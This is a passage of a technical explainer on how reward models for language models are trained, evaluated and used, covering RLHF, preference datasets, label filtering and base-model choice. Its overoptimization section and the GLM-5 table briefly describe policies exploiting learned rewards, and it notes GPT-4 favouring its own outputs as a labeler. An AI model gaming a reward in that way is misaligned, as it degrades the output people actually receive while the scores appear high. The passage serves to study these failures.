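# Learned Reward Models for Language Models: How They Are Built, Tested and Used, and How They Generalize

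## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. After training on many thousands of these comparisons, the reward model can score responses that nobody has compared. Developers then use its scores where human judges would be too slow or too expensive, to pick the best of several responses, sort training data, or guide the training of a second language model, called the *policy*, which writes the responses. Training a policy on rewards learned from human judgments is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

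Labelers, the people who make the comparisons, never see most of the responses that a reward model scores. The model's usefulness therefore depends on how well the preferences it learned from those comparisons apply to other responses.

### Why developers use comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and shifts toward those that earn a higher numerical reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores a summary or a piece of advice.

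One way around this is to have people write good responses and train the model to imitate them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that imitation training does not distinguish an invented fact from a poor choice among synonyms, and that it pushes the model to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones. Imitation also requires someone who can do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people can often recognize good behavior they could not produce themselves, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

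Christiano's group asked people to compare pieces of behavior rather than grade each one on a scale, because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. The systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for a person to judge every attempt. The group trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to score behavior, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did.

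### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training sequence that became standard. Its model, InstructGPT, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

1. Sample responses. OpenAI took prompts, mostly from users of its programming interface, and had its models write several responses to each. Most of the responses came from GPT-3 models that had already learned from human-written demonstrations.
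2. Collect comparisons. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, because each response meets every other one once.
3. Fit the reward model. The researchers took a model with 6 billion parameters that had learned from the demonstrations, replaced its output layer with one that gives a single number, and trained it to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.
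4. Use the scores. The policy wrote responses to some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring responses more probable.

Developers can then repeat these steps, with labelers comparing responses from the improved policy. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from the policies of step 1, with some from policies that had been through step 4. Its reward model was therefore trained less on the kind of response it would score during reinforcement learning.

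### From scores to probabilities

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices people make. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that labelers would choose A about 69% of the time. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

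The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 0.69. Adding a different amount for each prompt wouldn't change any prediction either, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 for a poem and 0.4 for an answer about taxes is therefore no reason to think the poem is the better response. Developers do set a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. This changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

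The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one response is much better than the other. Christiano's group did not believe this was true of their contractors, so they assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, however clear the case.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is *best-of-N*. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but each answer takes N times as much compute to generate.

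Reinforcement learning pays that cost once, in training, by changing the policy. Left alone, the policy could drift toward strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To get it, take responses from the trained policy, work out for each one how many times more probable it is now than it was under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero for an unchanged policy. It grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting model seldom wrote. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for response y to prompt x is

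R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, π₀(y|x) its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a response with a score of 1.2 that has become twenty times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the policy receives 0.9. The penalty has two purposes. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model learned its scores.

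Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of responses, and its KL divergence from the original policy depends only on N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give it as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 for 16 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000, so even very large samples stay fairly close to the original policy. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both while improving the policy and while making it worse. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between different methods.

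Developers also use reward models to filter training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants. In one, a language model writes many responses, a reward model ranks them, and developers fine-tune the language model on the highest-ranked ones. In another, the reward model selects preference pairs for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. The InstructGPT team also used its reward model's scores to decide which version of the demonstration-trained model to keep.

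### Three meanings of "generalize"

A learned score only approximates what people want, so researchers call it the *proxy reward*. To measure how good the approximation is, they need a reference to compare it with. Fresh human judgments would be best, but they are expensive, so experiments often use a *gold reward*, a reference that is treated as the true preferences. Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold reward, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. This design makes thousands of measurements affordable, but the gold reward is itself a learned model with its own errors, and its labels are more consistent than those of any group of people.

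Prompts or responses unlike those in the reward model's training data are *out-of-distribution*. They can differ from that data in several ways, and a reward model that handles one kind of difference well may fail on another.

A reward model may be used on prompts it wasn't trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model had little room to improve.

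The responses may come from other models, whose style and mistakes differ from those in the comparisons. In the same study, ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, matched labelers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models. On summaries from the RLHF policies, ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models' agreement was 62%. This result is encouraging but not a clean test, because the reward models were trained on labelers' comparisons of summaries from several policies, collected over the course of the project.

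The responses may instead have been optimized against the score itself. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both search for high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A harder search has more chances to find overrated responses. Stiennon's group trained policies against one reward model, letting some move much further from the starting point than others, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. This is *overoptimization*, the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*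 (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the true reward must fall.

A reward model's high accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that it will be accurate on new prompts, but much weaker evidence that it will stay accurate once a policy starts training on its scores.

### From game clips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of video clips rather than text. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no obvious reward formula. The reward model and the system it was training learned at the same time, and contractors kept comparing clips of the system's latest behavior. According to the paper, these ongoing comparisons kept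 the system from exploiting weak points in the learned reward.

Stiennon's team applied the idea to large language models on a single task, summarization. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of the continuous loop, which made it easier to check the labelers' work, and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times the size. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the RLHF models over the references by about 5%.

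InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to whatever users typed in. Labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had merely learned the tastes of particular labelers, by training on four fifths of the labelers and testing on the rest. The models predicted the preferences of the left-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The drop is small, but everyone in this test had passed the same screening for the same project, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

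### Where developers use reward models now

Learned reward models are now used alongside two other sources of reward, programmatic checks and rubrics. In a programmatic check, a program runs code against tests or compares a final answer with the known one. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, marks one by one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on automated essay feedback, explains that neither checks nor preferences were enough for its purpose, because no yes-or-no rule can settle whether feedback on an essay is good, and preference judgments are subjective and the policy can exploit them. A rubric breaks the question into weighted yes-or-no items.

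In three technical reports from 2026, Chinese developers describe using programs to judge responses where a program can do so, and a learned judge for much of the rest. Other laboratories may divide the work differently.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the company StepFun scores its model's responses. Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following. A verifier model checks science and mathematics answers, and in StepFun's internal test it did 2.0% better on average than a standard mathematics checker. For tasks without verifiable answers, a *generative reward model*, which gives its verdict as text, compares each response with a fixed reference response. The system also penalizes excessive length. It grades research reports against a rubric, marking each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied.

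For its general training stage, *GLM-5* (2026), from the developer Z.ai, mixes three signals, on the grounds that each one has a fault which the others can offset:

| Signal | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward models, which score a finished response | Steady signal, efficient training | Easier for the policy to exploit through superficial patterns |
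| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

These are the developer's own assessments, and Z.ai does not put numbers on them.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the InstructGPT recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For all other tasks, the company has replaced the *scalar reward model*, which outputs one number per response, with a generative reward model that uses rubric-guided data. The same network writes and judges the responses, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a small set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores. However, a network that judges its own responses may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing them.

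The rewards in DeepSeek-V4 also affect the final model indirectly. Reinforcement learning trains more than ten specialist models, and the final model then learns to match their output probabilities on text it writes itself.

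## Gathering preference data

The comparisons in a preference dataset limit what a reward model can learn from it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's *measurable preferences*, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its *expressed preferences*, which are the differences that predict the labels. If the two responses to every prompt are equally polite, the developer can't learn from the labels whether people like politeness, no matter how many labels it buys.

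### Choosing labelers, responses and topics

The first general-purpose datasets relied on crowdworkers and volunteers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rates two of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, as low in quality because their builders did little to check the labels or used responses from weak models. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's judgments instead of people's. LMArena collects votes from visitors to its website, who compare answers from two chatbots. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the chip company NVIDIA used contractors to find people with software engineering experience for code, people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics, and fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English.

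These groups have different tastes. Movva and colleagues found that a flippant joke makes a response more likely to be preferred on LMArena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF.

The method of generating responses also affects what developers can learn from people's preferences. For two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, with settings that made the output more random, and they differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with "diverse values", and these differed more in content, such as whether they gave practical steps or advice on mindset. The Community Alignment method is better for learning which values people favor.

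People agree less often on which response is better when the two are close in quality, and some pairs contain no usable preference, such as two responses that both ask the user to clarify a vague question. However, responses written independently tend to differ in length and layout as well as quality, and *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reward model may learn those superficial differences instead of quality. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested whether models learn more from pairs with dissimilar text than from a random sample of the same size. A model with 350 million parameters often did, but the choice of pairs made little difference for models with a billion or more.

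The mix of topics has less predictable effects. HelpSteer3-Preference is 46% general chat, 22% code, 20% multilingual and 12% science and mathematics, with unsafe prompts filtered out. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the dataset and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that check whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The model trained only on code did worse on both benchmarks' code questions than the one trained only on science and mathematics. This is likely because the benchmarks test only whether code is correct, while the annotators also judged comments and coding style.

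Combining all the parts didn't give the best result either. A reward model trained on the multilingual part alone scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 78.5% for one trained on the whole dataset. But the multilingual model produced a weaker policy than a model trained on the three English parts, which had a lower RM-Bench score. When the team used the reward models to train a policy, the policy's score on Arena Hard, a test of chat ability, rose from 62.4 to 69.8 with the multilingual model and to 87.0 with the English one.

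### Early evidence on dataset size

In 2024, Shen and colleagues compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a set of LMArena votes, and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on increasing amounts of each. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset improved with more data. The improvement was largest for SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data added 2.4 to 4.7%.

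On RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, more preference data often made no difference to a reward model's score and sometimes lowered it. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was the best dataset for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, later found much the same with newer data. They trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 open datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. The model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, which has only about 40,000 pairs, averaged 68.2.

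### How two recent datasets filter their labels

For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators labeled each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could search the web but not use a language model. NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart. Suppose five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. NVIDIA keeps the first three labels, and their average of 1.67 rounds to a final score of 2. The public release includes pairs with a final score of 0, but NVIDIA didn't train reward models on them.

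The release has 40,476 pairs, and over 6,400 annotators took part. Their agreement is 0.89 on a statistic where 1 is perfect. NVIDIA calculated this after removing outlying labels and disputed pairs, so it overstates the annotators' initial agreement.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI instead gathered 40 million existing pairs from public datasets and looked for the ones worth keeping. Over 99% contain text written by language models.

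1. Annotators label a small set by a written protocol. They get AI-written notes on what a good response to the prompt needs, and may use search engines and language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tests it on the human-labeled ones. For each tested pair, a program retrieves similar unlabeled pairs: eight if the reward model was wrong, otherwise 8(1 − p) rounded up, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. A p of 0.6 brings in four pairs, and a p of 0.95 brings in one.
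3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Steps 2 and 3 run for eight rounds and produce about a million pairs.
4. Automatic filters process the rest. One compares each existing label with a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds.

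This left 26 million pairs. People who checked random samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals.

The team tested the value of filtering on an earlier version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. About 290,000 filtered pairs, in contrast, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. The average benchmark scores after eight rounds show how much of this came from people:

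| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

These results are strong evidence against adding unfiltered data, but they are less informative about contested preferences. The annotators prioritized pairs with a fairly objective answer, and the team suspects that its benchmarks also favor clear-cut pairs.

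### Human and AI labels

Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-labeled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took from ten seconds to five minutes. Some of the authors labeled pairs without pay, so labels might cost more in a commercial project. For planning, they assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for a pair that goes through the automatic filters. At those prices, $25,000 buys 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels or 2.5 million filtered pairs.

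The team also measured how often different methods reproduced its human-verified labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is biased toward the combined methods, because the reference labels came from people using AI tools and the examples in the last row came from the same set. It still suggests that human labelers' working conditions matter a great deal. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while labels from those who followed the full protocol, with notes and tools, improved it by 3.2.

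AI and human labelers make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and a reward model trained on its labels can inherit that preference. Human annotators often lack the expertise to check mathematics or code, and Liu and colleagues found language models with tools more reliable for this work. Judging benchmark pairs as a group, the team's AI labelers were better than its best reward model at recognizing correct answers (89.6% vs. 87.2%) but worse at predicting LMArena users' votes (75.7% vs. 79.8%). It makes sense to use AI labels where an answer can be checked and to save human labeling for questions of taste.

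### Getting more than a label from an AI teacher

When developers use a language model as a labeler, or *teacher*, they usually collect only its choice between two responses. *RM-Distiller* also uses the teacher's ability to edit, score and write.

The teacher explains what is wrong with a rejected response and then changes as little as possible to fix it. In the paper's example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list. The rejected response gives `L[0]`, and the corrected one is the same sentence with `L[-1]`. The two have almost the same length and layout, so the reward model has to learn from the error itself.

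The teacher then gives both responses a score, s, and training pushes the gap between the reward model's own scores, r, toward the gap between the teacher's:

loss = [(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − (s(chosen) − s(rejected))]²

If the teacher's scores are 8 and 5 and the reward model's scores differ by 1, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. An ordinary preference label records only which response is better, so a small improvement counts as much as a large one. The reward model is also trained to predict the teacher's own responses word by word, so that it keeps its general language ability while learning to score.

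Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model with 10,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the teacher. The RewardBench score rose from 70.3 with plain labels to 79.5. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more polished style, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 32.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model still usually scored the worse, more polished response higher. When the team started from the dataset's existing preference labels instead, plain training scored 43.2% on the hard part and *RM-Distiller* 42.0%.

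### Finding out what a dataset rewards

Developers can look for preferences in a dataset before they train a reward model on it. Movva and colleagues turn each response in a pair into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few features at a time, then finds differences that recur across pairs. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and they keep only the descriptions that prove accurate on other pairs. These steps don't require labels, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in useful ways before paying annotators.

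Once the data is labeled, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. These few features capture about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The method is meant for subjective questions, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on the votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of *RewardBench 2* (2025), where guessing gives 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly raised the score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. A developer who reverses these labels is overruling the voters, and so is deciding what the model should value as well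 as repairing the data.

Other patterns arise only because of which prompts were used. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, apparently because it was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model trained on this data could also penalize mentions of sustainability when they are relevant.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) presents an earlier method that uses language models to compress a dataset into a short list of written principles. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, this method found fewer significant preferences and missed the preference against refusals in LMArena votes.

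### Overlap with benchmarks

If test prompts appear in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. In 2024, the RewardBench team warned that about 5,000 of the training prompts for *Skywork-Reward* (2024) might overlap with the benchmark. The Skywork team removed the overlapping pairs and retrained, and the scores went up, so the overlap had not been inflating them. The Skywork team also found RewardBench prompts in another public dataset, Preference 700K.

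The usual remedy is to search for shared strings of words. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, although about 23% of the matches were false alarms. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a narrower rule that removes a prompt if it matches a benchmark prompt exactly, or if the two share both wording and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. *RouteLLM* (2024), which describes a system for directing queries to different language models, instead compares embeddings, a method that can also catch reworded prompts.

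These searches cover only the preference data, but the base model's training data may have included the test. To limit this risk, *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts written by people, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model.

A training set can also resemble a test without sharing any prompts. Liu and colleagues compared open datasets on seven benchmarks, one of which consists of LMArena votes. A set of 100,000 LMArena votes gave the highest score on that benchmark, 69.4%, but averaged only 61.7 across all seven.

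### Checks to run on a dataset

| Check | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Before labeling, list how the paired responses differ | Preferences that the labels won't be able to measure |
| Count how often the first response wins | Labelers or response models that favor one position |
| Have other people relabel a random sample | Wrong labels, and questions on which people disagree |
| List the features that predict the labels | Unsafe or accidental preferences |
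| Train on 10–25% of the data, then on all of it | Whether the extra pairs add anything |
| Train on each source alone, then on all together | Sources that make the combined data worse |
| Search for benchmark prompts | Test scores that can't be trusted |

Shen and colleagues also recommend reversing some labels at random and retraining. With 30% reversed, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, because random reversals usually don't change which response most labels favor. If 90% of labelers would choose response A, for example, reversing 30% of the labels still leaves A with 66%. The reversals do move the reward model's predicted probabilities toward 0.5. This happened faster for HH-RLHF than for some other datasets, which may mean that its labels were already noisier. The test doesn't detect errors that all point the same way, such as LMArena's votes against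 correct refusals. A reward model learns those as preferences, so developers need to read the pairs themselves.

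## Choosing the starting model and its size

Preference datasets are small compared with the text that language models learn from. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million comparisons, or about 30 billion tokens (word fragments), while ordinary pretraining uses trillions. A reward model therefore gets most of its knowledge of facts, code and language from its *base model*, the language model it starts from. It can also pick up some of that model's values, which a later section covers.

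### Which training stage to start from

Most chat models go through several stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, instruction tuning teaches it to imitate good answers, and preference training makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer. A developer can build a reward model from a copy of the model saved after any of these stages.

The Allen Institute for AI released such copies for Tulu 3, its chat model built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Tulu 3's preference training used DPO, and its final stage used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model from each copy on one small dataset and tested it on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* did the same with about 350,000 preference pairs and its own, harder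 benchmark, so the scores below are comparable only within a column.

| Starting model | Ahrabian and colleagues | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after the final stage | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own chat model | 83.2 | 72.8 |

In both studies, starting from an instruction-tuned model worked better than starting from one with pretraining alone. Ahrabian and colleagues found most of the gain on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.9%, and on difficult chat questions, where it rose from 53.7% to 70.8%. Accuracy on ordinary chat questions was already about 94% and barely changed.

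Preference training lowered the score in the first study but made almost no difference in the second. In the first, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 85.8% after instruction tuning to 78.5% after the final stage. The amount of preference data may explain the mixed results, since *RewardBench 2* found the instruction-tuned copy slightly ahead with either of its two datasets alone and slightly behind with both combined. *RewardBench 2* also tried more training settings on the instruction-tuned copy and reported the best run for each model, which slightly favors that copy.

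Llama 3.1 Instruct did better in the second study than any version of Tulu 3, although both come from the same pretrained model. An instruction-tuned model is a sensible default, but finished chat models are worth testing too. For reinforcement learning, the choice also depends on the policy, because a reward model tends to work better if it shares the policy's lineage.

### Choosing among model families

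In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench started from Llama 3 models. Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether this was a good default by training reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. The best model in each size group beat the Llama model by between 3% and 14%, and the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently strong. All of these models are from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but the differences are large enough to make trying more than one family worthwhile.

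Published benchmark scores can help narrow the list. Many correlated at 0.8 or higher with the accuracy of the resulting reward model. However, the top five or ten models on a benchmark often did not make the best reward models. A regression that combined two coding tests, an instruction-following test, a toxicity test and the number of parameters predicted the best models more reliably, with 18% more overlap on average than the best single benchmark. The researchers fitted the final regression to the same 40 models, so it may be less accurate for new ones.

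### Pretraining on forum votes

Developers can also give the base model some practice at judging before they use their human comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced this method, *preference-model pretraining*, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used it for Anthropic's reward models:

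1. Pretrain a language model on ordinary text.
2. Collect comparisons from public websites, and train the model to score the better response higher. On the question-and-answer site StackExchange, for example, the answer with more votes counts as the better one. Anthropic also used Reddit and Wikipedia, and set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth of its value in step 1.
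3. Fine-tune the model on the much smaller set of human comparisons, with a learning rate a hundredth of that in step 1.

By step 3 the model can already score responses, so the human comparisons mainly need to adjust what it rewards. Askell's group found that the earlier training made training on small human datasets more effective, and that the benefit carried over to different datasets. But the group had only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested on data similar to the training data.

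Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tested a much larger forum stage. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. Training on the StackExchange pairs gave a RewardBench score of 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics section alone gave 83.3, which suggests that the model was learning something more general than the topic. Pairs of answers one or two votes apart were about as useful as pairs more than ten votes apart.

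They then built 15 million pairs from StackExchange and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once.

POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), another pretraining method from 2025, uses responses sampled from different language models instead of votes. The reward model is given one response as a reference and learns to score a second response to the same prompt higher if it came from the same language model than if it came from a different one. Developers can generate any amount of this data. However, the data doesn't show which responses are good, so the reward model still has to learn what people prefer from human rankings in a later stage. Unlike WorldPM, POLAR also needs a reference response when it scores new ones.

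### What improved with scale in WorldPM

Wang and colleagues measured each model's loss on 12 test sets as training went on. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct choice, so lower is better. The results differed by type of test:

| Type of test | What the model must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a well-written response that is wrong, incomplete or off-topic | Loss fell steadily with more data at all three sizes |
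| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, code, science or instruction following | The 1.5B model didn't improve on any test, the 7B model improved slightly on two, and the 72B model improved on all |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of LMArena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon leveled off or rose, and the 72B model was no clearly better than the 7B model |

With more training, the 7B model got worse on some of the harder objective tests, including GPQA's science questions. A developer who tested only small models would have concluded that reward models learn nothing about correctness from forum votes.

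The researchers think that style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of forum pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose. A model that no longer rewards length will do worse on a test whose labelers still prefer longer answers.

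To check this, they adjusted the test results for style. For each pair, they took the difference in the reward model's scores and added weighted differences in length, lists, headers and bold text, choosing the weights that best predicted the labels. If the labelers favor long responses, the length term can account for that, so the reward model is no longer penalized for ignoring length.

After this adjustment, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on GPT-4's choices, where it remained slightly behind. Style had therefore obscured some of the benefit of size. But more training data still didn't help, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The adjustment also made almost no difference to the results for HelpSteer2, the set labeled by trained annotators, so style can't be the reason those results didn't improve.

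The paper also suggests that people disagree about subjective questions. Disagreement limits how low the loss can go, which could explain why it leveled off, but not why it sometimes rose. The loss would rise only if the forum voters and the test's labelers preferred different things, or if the model became too confident in its choices.

Results on two benchmarks give some evidence of a conflict in taste. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses and had AI judges rate the picks. On Arena Hard, whose instructions tell the judge to value concise answers, the results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose instructions don't mention conciseness, the 72B model did best after 600,000 pairs.

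### What forum pretraining adds after fine-tuning

Forum pretraining helped with subjective preferences once the researchers had fine-tuned the models on human or AI comparisons. The table shows style-adjusted accuracy without and with the forum stage. In the mathematics test, the model has to identify the correct answer. The votes come from LMArena.

| Fine-tuning pairs | 7B, mathematics | 72B, mathematics | 72B, user votes |
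|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 71.0 → 71.6 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| 100,000 | 71.8 → 74.4 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| 800,000 | 79.0 → 80.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

Forum pretraining helped the 72B model most when there was little fine-tuning data. In mathematics, adding it to fine-tuning on the 7,000 pairs improved results about three quarters as much as replacing those pairs with the 800,000. In predicting votes, it improved results a little over half as much. Results on safety tests were mixed, and the 72B model showed no consistent gain.

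### The 2022 accuracy formula

Developers with a limited budget have to choose between a larger model and more comparisons. Bai and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by training reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on different amounts of Anthropic's helpfulness data. Accuracy on held-out pairs roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000),

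where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. (In base 10 it would be 1.8.) The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so:

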